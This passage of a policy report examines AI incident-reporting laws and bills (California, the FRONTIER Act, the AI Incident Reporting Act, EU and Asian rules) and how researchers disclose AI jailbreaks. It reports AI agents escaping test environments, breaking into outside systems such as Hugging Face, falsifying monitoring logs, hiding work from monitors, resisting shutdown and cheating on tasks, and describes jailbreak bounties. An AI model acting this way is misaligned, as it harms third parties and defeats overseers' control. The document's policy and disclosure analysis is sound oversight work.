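**Warnings.** The software's maker needs the technical details over the weekend to write a fix. Other users need to know only how to protect themselves until the fix is ready, for example by switching off one feature. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and the public. California's law does not list companies among those who may receive an incident report. Officials could presumably still issue a warning without sharing the report itself, but with an express power they would not have to settle that question during an emergency.

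**Follow-up questions.** Once the immediate danger is over, officials will want to see the agent's instructions, its logs and any earlier warnings. LaRoche notes that the American state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report. An office that can read only what a company chooses to submit will struggle to find omissions. It needs the right to request records and interview staff, and a penalty for incomplete answers, which the European Commission already has.

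**Investigation.** Most reports will not justify a full inquiry, so the recipient needs a rule for choosing which ones to investigate. Officials could investigate when an agent has reached an outside system, when the cause remains unclear after the company's final report, or when similar incidents keep occurring. The company should not be able to veto an investigation. LawAI (2026), the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, also calls for reporting laws to come with the ability to investigate serious incidents and for governments to define their response before the next incident occurs.

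**Publication.** California's annual summary will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so the totals will omit any reports from the public that it leaves unread. Engineers would also learn very little from totals, since knowing that the state received two reports of loss of control would not help another developer secure its test environment. A short case study, published after the software's maker had repaired the flaw, could explain how the agent escaped and which alarm failed.

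**Changes to the rules.** California's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents were therefore influencing policy, even though the state's reporting threshold probably excluded most of them.

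The proposed shutdown power could make companies less candid, because a developer that reports an escape might lose the use of its model the next day. The state could reduce this fear by publishing the conditions for a shutdown and by penalizing concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

### Confidentiality, lawsuits and anonymity

Companies have good reason to worry about who will read their reports, because a full report may describe an unfixed flaw or reveal how a developer trains its models. The public-records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois address that worry.

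Critics can reply that secrecy also hides negligence. Wei and Heim cite manufacturers that used protective orders and confidential settlements in court to keep product defects from the public. Openness also lets outsiders help. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face breach, many of the best questions came from academics, commentators and employees of rival AI companies. They could not have helped if the only account had been a confidential filing.

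Secrecy about a flaw should therefore end once the flaw is no longer dangerous. An authority could keep the original report confidential but publish a summary naming the company, perhaps 90 days after the repair. The company could ask officials to leave out specific technical details or trade secrets, but it would have to justify each request on grounds other than embarrassment.

#### Use in litigation

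A report exempt from public-records requests may still end up in court. A person suing the developer might ask for its copy, and California's reporting section has no rule on whether a court may admit it as evidence. Wei and Heim write that fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting, and they advise lawmakers to settle the question in advance.

American transport law offers a compromise. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident, but litigants can still use the separate factual reports by the board's investigators. This lets the board state its view of the cause without deciding who should pay damages.

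An AI law could apply the same idea to a developer's own report. If the medical supplier sued over the damage to its server, the developer's report, including its frank analysis of what staff did wrong, could not be used at trial. The supplier could still obtain the agent's logs, the engineers' messages and their testimony.

This partly answers the objection that legal protection lets companies escape responsibility, because victims can still use the underlying evidence. But a candid analysis can be the most persuasive evidence in a case, and some victims would lose without it. The protection should at least depend on the report being prompt and truthful, so a company that concealed an incident for months should get none. Regulators would also need to be free to act on the reports, or a company could protect itself from a fine by reporting the incident.

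#### Anonymity

Hiding a company's name from the authority makes little sense for a serious incident, because officials would have nobody to question. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems identify the company, at least to the recipient. Anonymity is more useful for individual employees, because fear of being identified is a main reason people do not report. That fear persists even in systems that do not collect names.

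Requiring a company to report incidents may also discourage its staff from reporting them internally. Wei and Heim cite research from other fields in which people reported less to their own organizations when the government required those organizations to pass on reports that were not anonymous. An engineer who stored a password in the wrong place may not tell her company if she expects the government to receive her name. The law should therefore require reports to name the company and a contact person, but let the company describe everyone else by role.

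Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could also let companies anonymize and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for uncovering problems. However, this could hide a developer's poor record by mixing its reports with those of its competitors. The option is reasonable for minor near misses, where officials mainly want to see patterns, but it would defeat the purpose of reporting a break-in.

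### Passing information to other governments

A state office may receive information that it cannot evaluate. Suppose a quarterly summary of risk from internal use shows that an unreleased model has been hiding parts of its work from a monitor. Nobody has been hurt, and this does not meet the definition of an incident. The people best able to judge the behavior may work for the federal government.

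Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of these assessments. California, for example, limits access to staff with "a specific need to know". The restriction helps protect summaries that may describe valuable unreleased models and the weaknesses in their safeguards. A leak could help someone steal a model, and fear of leaks could lead companies to include less detail.

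But a summary that stays within a state agency costs the company nearly as much to produce as one that is shared more widely, and does far less good. States often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security, as Arnold and Llerena also argue. Legislatures could keep the need-to-know rule and name a federal technical body that may receive the summaries under the same restrictions. Each agency could record who opened the summaries, so that investigators could trace a leak.

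Incidents also cross national borders. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 55 reports fall under the same confidentiality rules, so a report to the AI Office about an American model could legally reach an American authority.

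The wording may cause difficulty because the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have much of the relevant expertise, are not regulators in the ordinary sense. It may also cause difficulty for an American state office, which regulates but does not represent the country. The agreements should name the bodies that may receive information and cover urgent warnings as well as completed reports.

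Older industries pass information upward through several levels. American pesticide reports move through linked local, state and national systems, and each level can filter out cases that matter only locally. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. The United States would not yet qualify for an AI scheme with the same rule, because its AI reporting duties come from individual states.

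More countries are building the technical capacity to take part. In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to establish an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. Such an institute can help interpret incident reports from abroad, but its government still needs a legal way to receive them.

### Signs that a recipient is failing

An office can receive reports for years without making anyone safer. Most signs that it is failing also have an innocent explanation, so a legislature needs a way to tell whether the office is failing.

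| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | No incident met the threshold | Compare with press reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures |
| No follow-up questions | The reports were complete | Have an outside expert review a sample |
| No warnings to other companies | Nobody else was exposed | Ask victims and suppliers how they learned of the danger |
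| No published lessons | The flaws are still unrepaired | Require a date for reconsidering each case |
| No change to the rules | The existing rules worked | Look for incidents with the same cause |

California shows why the comparison with outside evidence matters. By the August hearing, more than seven months after reporting became compulsory, the state's knowledge of the recent incidents still came from voluntary disclosures. The high reporting threshold probably explains this better than any failing by Cal OES, and hiring more staff would not fix it. If companies were filing reports and Cal OES asked no questions about them, the legislature would have to look at the office's staff and powers instead.

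## Bills in the US Congress and rules in other countries

No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws since June 2026, but none had passed by early December. The House has been slow to take up even the AI bills its committees approved. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

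Three of the proposals have reporting terms specific enough to compare.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those the Commerce Department designates | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Must someone be harmed? | No | No | Only for one of the four kinds of incident |
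| Ordinary deadline | 7 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million, for each day of a violation | $1 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day |
| State AI laws | Remain in force | No state rules on developing models for three years | Federal rules replace state ones on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
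| Status | Referred to a House committee | Draft whose core became the FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees, since revised |

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, covers only reporting. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would have to report incidents. The bill sets no threshold for training compute, which avoids a weakness of the state laws, under which the developer of a dangerous model has no duty to report if training used slightly too little computing power. However, no developer would have to report anything until the Secretary had chosen the models.

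A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- a model's behavior showed it attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- someone stole model weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model tried to copy weights out by itself;
- a model had abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important systems;
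- a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believed this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- a model had abilities that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise build;
- one of the above was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it;
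- anything else the Secretary added by regulation.

The near-miss clause is the most carefully drafted of these. It requires a developer to report an incident when luck prevented the harm, such as when an agent tries a stolen password on a power company's server and fails only because the company had changed the password that morning. The clause does not apply if the developer's own controls blocked the attempt, which excludes most of the routine cases in which a safeguard worked.

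But many of those cases would still be reportable under the first trigger, which covers attempts as well as successes and sets no minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that tries to get around a permission check is attempting to circumvent a safeguard, even if the check holds and the attempt has no consequences. The bill exempts behavior that comes solely from a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. Since models often try to cheat on hard tasks, the Commerce Department could receive thousands of trivial reports. The bill directs the Secretary to minimize "undue reporting burden", so regulations could add a severity test.

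The first report can be incomplete, but it must include what the developer knows about the cause and any safeguard that failed. The developer would then add information as it emerged. The Secretary must set a faster deadline for activity that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of such activity. The drafting is less clear for other reports. Congress would hear within 30 days about any report "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill means a supplemental report. Under a literal reading, Congress might never learn of a less urgent incident if the developer filed only one report.

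The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses to find out whether a company had complied with the reporting law. This power would help expose a concealed incident but would be less useful for finding the cause of a properly reported one.

Companies would get unusually strong protection in return for reporting. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. For example, if a company reported that it had broken its own published safety framework, California could not fine it based on that report. Governments could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, and a victim could still sue on evidence obtained independently. This protection goes well beyond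 what American transport law gives to accident reports, and it should lead companies to report more candidly.

PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism and thought a separate reporting measure could move faster than a comprehensive law. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agreed that the bill's narrow scope might help. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) so far lists one Republican sponsor and no Democrats.

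A narrow bill also leaves open what officials should do about a runaway model after reading the report. Moran addressed that in a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Homeland Security would therefore have the power to stop a model, but reports would go to Commerce under the reporting bill.

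### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a much larger proposal in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) puts it at 269 pages. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, but the draft defined such incidents more broadly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident could qualify without death, injury or loss of property. However, the draft left out the states' deception category, so developers would not have had to report an incident solely because a model falsified its own monitoring logs.

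The fines were also larger than the states'. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the office receiving the reports, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with its appropriation of $15 million, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

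The dispute was mostly over preemption, the blocking of state laws by federal law. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption would have applied to models of every size, although the federal duties covered only the most capable ones.

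The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* was more enthusiastic, describing the draft as a straightforward trade of federal transparency duties for a temporary limit on the states.

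The sponsors accepted much of this criticism. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with a 72-hour deadline and narrower preemption.

#### What the July text would make reportable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the four categories in the state definition but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. The other two categories, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, remain close to the states' versions.

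OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, 2026. If one of the models was above the training threshold, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 23, the day the bill appeared. Moran's bill would have required one by July 27 if Commerce had already designated the model. The FRONTIER Act would also have covered the 80 or so incidents alleged in California's lawsuit, if they involved frontier models and met the bill's definition of "loss of control".

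But the bill does not define that phrase. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and attacks another company is clearly out of control, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers an agent that ignores an instruction once and stops when told. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about the term "critical safety incident" in another proposal. It notes that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, nobody had settled which incidents had to be reported under it. Congress could avoid repeating this problem by listing a few examples in the statute.

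#### What would happen to the report

The bill requires about as little information in an incident report as California does, although the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Like the state laws, it sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, with the notice going to a law enforcement agency, and requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

Unlike the state laws, the bill applies its fines for failing to report to frontier developers of every size, including investor-funded start-ups with no revenue. Any developer that unlawfully went ten days without reporting an incident could face $10 million in fines.

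State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue for the same penalties, so states could help enforce the federal rule that would replace their own. This might make companies less candid, because the reporting section has nothing like Moran's bar on using reports in court. The section also does not let the Under Secretary subpoena logs or question staff, so officials would depend heavily on what the company chose to submit.

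The July text also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as the states do. The reporting threshold is much lower, which is right, because officials need warning before a danger becomes that large. But the reporting section does not require the Under Secretary to pass a worrying report to the Secretary.

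According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary could raise the training threshold, but the text provides no power to lower it. This odd restriction is based on the assumption that dangerous models will always need more computing power, yet Anthropic reports that one of the models in its own recent incidents was not a frontier model.

#### Supporters and critics

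The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued for one national standard in place of differing state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A developer would file one incident report with the federal government instead of separate reports in three states. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but asked for further improvements, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

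Other groups still objected to giving up state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized the lack of a channel for whistleblowers, which is a serious omission in a reporting law. An employee could use the public channel, but the Under Secretary would not have to read the report, and the bill would not stop the employer from retaliating.

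*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face breach. Containment rules would address the cause of such incidents, while the July text mostly ensures that officials hear about them.

By September the debate had moved further from preemption. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

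### The newer bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. If that does not change, a federal law would set a minimum, and companies might again have to file reports in several places. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The 72-hour deadline and the triggers described above come from the July text, so a company should check them against the revision before relying on them.

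Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy are drafting the SAFE AI Act. They had published an outline two weeks earlier (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

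Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

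| | Who evaluates models | What the government could do | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval for a release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Survive |
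| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no license | Block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some do not survive |

These bills aim mainly to catch a dangerous model before its release, and Hashim and colleagues do not mention incident reporting in their comparison. Incident reporting is still needed alongside testing, because agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests and a model can pass an evaluation and misbehave later. The SAFE AI Act might make officials less dependent on a company's reports, because a government evaluator working inside the company could notice an escape directly.

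The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would give a company like Hugging Face a clearer route to compensation, but the developer would have more to lose by describing such an action frankly. The liability rules would therefore work best alongside limited protection for prompt and truthful reports.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, however, would begin almost immediately.

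### Earlier bills, and the White House Accord

Proposals in 2024 were more modest. That June, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI companies could report failures and security breaches. Bills that year also focused on tracking. The Secure AI Act would have set up a database of voluntary incident reports and added AI flaws to the government's existing vulnerability records. A House committee approved a related bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, in September, five days after its introduction (Open States, 2024). Neither bill became law.

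The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government or any other outside party.

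*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. If a model did so anyway, the board committee would hear about it and make sure the company fixed the problem, but the government might not hear about it.

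The companies later agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the dated commitments concerns incident reports. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted, however, that its measures might eventually belong in law, and if Congress took that up, an incident-reporting duty would be an obvious addition.

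### The OECD's common framework

Governments that write reporting rules will want to compare the reports they receive. The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 criteria for describing an event, such as what happened, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI system was involved. A country can use the criteria in its own reporting form and add questions to suit its laws.

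The framework is like a shared questionnaire. It sets no deadline, names no authority to receive the answers and does not require any company to report. The OECD counts an event as an "incident" only if it causes actual harm, so two countries could use identical forms and still collect very different cases if one also asked for near misses.

### China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China and India set very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, but not for reporting AI behavior. China's national measures took effect on November 1, 2025, and cover anyone who operates a network in the country, which would include a company running a chatbot. Most operators have four hours to report an incident that reaches the official "relatively major" level, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data is enough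 to reach that level. Operators must file a fuller report within 30 days of resolving the incident.

An AI company would therefore have to report quickly if attackers stole its users' conversations. But it might not have to report that its own agent deceived testers in a closed environment, because such deception may not damage a network or its data. China's separate duty to report illegal content would not cover the deception either.

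India gives organizations six hours to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. Its 2022 list of reportable incidents includes attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. This wording fits attacks on AI systems better than attacks by them, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent would still have to report it like any other intrusion. In November 2025, India's government published nonbinding AI governance guidelines that recommend a national database of AI incidents.

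South Korea's general AI law took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with the most computing power must assess risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Officials should be able to judge from these results whether a company is prepared, but submitting them is different from having to report a particular escape within days. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

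The United Kingdom had no AI incident-reporting law at the end of 2025, though its government had promised in 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services, data centers and certain technology suppliers to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours. The bill could apply to an AI developer because it runs a large data center, but not because of how its models behave.

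### The US–China channel

Governments will need to talk to each other about some incidents, especially if one country mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. American officials could use such a channel to explain quickly that a company's test had gone wrong. But they would have to know about the test first, and for now they depend on the company, the victim or a state agency to tell them.

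## How outside security researchers report flaws to AI developers

People outside AI companies often find flaws in released models before the flaws cause an incident. If these people can quickly report a flaw to the right person, the company may be able to fix it before it hurts anyone. Software companies settled on a way of handling such reports decades ago. AI developers follow it for flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs, but much less for flaws in how a model behaves.

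### How disclosure works in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking software lets one patient read another's records. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the company that can fix the flaw first and publishes her findings later, at an agreed time:

1. She stops testing once she sees private data, and sends a report through the channel in the company's disclosure policy.
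2. The company reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and agrees on a publication date with her, usually within a few months.
3. The company writes a fix and gets it to customers.
4. The company publishes a notice crediting her, and she is free to publish the details.

Some companies also pay for reports through programs called bug bounties. If many products share the flawed code, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has accepted such reports since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies and arranges when to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system. In return, the researcher stays quiet while attackers could still exploit the flaw.

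### Why AI flaws are harder to handle

The booking software fails the same way every time, but an AI model may not. If a jailbreak works in three attempts out of 20, an engineer who tries it once has an 85% chance of seeing the model refuse, and may dismiss the report as a mistake. If the attempts are independent, she needs 19 for a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once.

Checking a fix is even harder. If the company's fix cuts an attack's success rate to one in 100, someone who retests it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing only refusals. An attacker who automates a thousand attempts can still expect about ten successes. A useful report therefore includes how often the flaw appeared and in how many attempts, and a useful reply includes the same figures after the fix.

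The engineer also has to know exactly what the researcher was using. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers consulted for the paper said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, since local law may matter. Most forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box.

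Because jailbreaks often carry over to other companies' models, a researcher may have to file the same report many times. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

Companies disagree about how fixable these flaws are. Google has said that repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each side may be right about different flaws, but even a partial fix is worth having, and a company must know about a flaw to attempt one.

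### The channels that exist

| Channel | What it covers | Who can use it | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty | Ordinary software flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Usually anyone | Often, once the company agrees |
| Safety bounty | Chosen kinds of jailbreak, such as those that yield help with biological weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with the company's consent |
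| Open flaw report | Depends on the company, from any bad answer to one kind of jailbreak | Anyone | Depends on the company |
| Invited evaluation | Whatever the agreement covers | Organizations the company chooses | Subject to the agreement |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists four ways for outsiders to report flaws: a disclosure policy, a security bounty run through Bugcrowd, a form for unexpected model behavior, and testing by outside groups such as METR and Apollo. More than 100 outsiders, who together spoke 45 languages, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o model before release.

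The safety bounties are the most contentious of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, since publishing it could help someone build a weapon, but it is much harder to defend once the jailbreak is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The companies also judge each report's severity themselves, often by criteria they don't publish.

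Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. In 2026 the US government cut off access to its Claude Fable 5 model days after launch, reportedly over a jailbreak that got the model to help with hacking. Anthropic then opened an unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks of that kind. Anyone may submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating how serious such jailbreaks are. As of August, it had no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, where publishing too early could do the most damage.

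Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), by contrast, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Longpre and colleagues found, however, that Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

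Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some AI developers don't respond to researchers' reports, since acknowledging a report creates a record that a future victim could use against them. Having too few staff to answer reports could also explain it, so the motive is hard to prove.

### The legal risks

A researcher who tests a model without an invitation will probably break the developer's terms of service, because those terms forbid users from seeking the harmful answers that safety tests look for. The developer can then close her account, which she may need for all her other work.

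Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what looked like plagiarism in its images. Their evidence comes largely from their own experience and that of colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. This omission probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

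Lawsuits are rarer than account bans but more frightening. In the United States, several laws could apply:

- **Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization. It is unclear how far this covers a person who merely types unusual prompts. OpenAI has nevertheless accused the New York Times of hacking, over tests the newspaper ran for its copyright lawsuit against the company.
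- **Copyright.** Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and software counts as such a work.
- **Fraud.** Some tests involve pretending to be someone else, such as opening accounts under invented names to see whether a model treats them differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that federal wire fraud law and state identity laws may reach such work, and that researchers have little guidance on them.
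- **Illegal content.** Generating certain images can be a crime whatever the purpose, so a researcher who checks whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material may commit an offense by succeeding.

Researchers tried to remove the copyright risk through a 2023 petition for an exemption from section 1201 that would let them study bias in generative AI. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice. The office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from elsewhere, such as terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. An older exemption still covers good-faith security research, but testing for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

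Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. However, the policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is written specifically about security flaws.

### The safe harbor proposal

The Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that companies could remove much of the risk themselves. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues had asked them to do so by making two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy and would waive any terms of service that forbade the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize those researchers' accounts, and it would offer an appeal and restore any account it had penalized by mistake.

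In return, the researcher would have to test only the systems the policy covered, avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbor protects a researcher depends largely on who decides whether she acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but both companies kept that decision for themselves. A researcher can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw whenever her findings embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone independent to be able to review the decision. Universities or nonprofits could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the accounts they approved.

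A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it can't protect them from prosecution or from other people's lawsuits, so governments would have to address the legal risk of tests that might produce illegal content.

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic's open program for hacking jailbreaks came two years later and is much narrower. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers still could not be sure that safe harbors protected work on jailbreaks.

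### One report for many companies

In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center alongside the safe harbors, in a paper summarized in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The center would send each report to every company with the same flaw and publicly track their responses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could be used to route the reports. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

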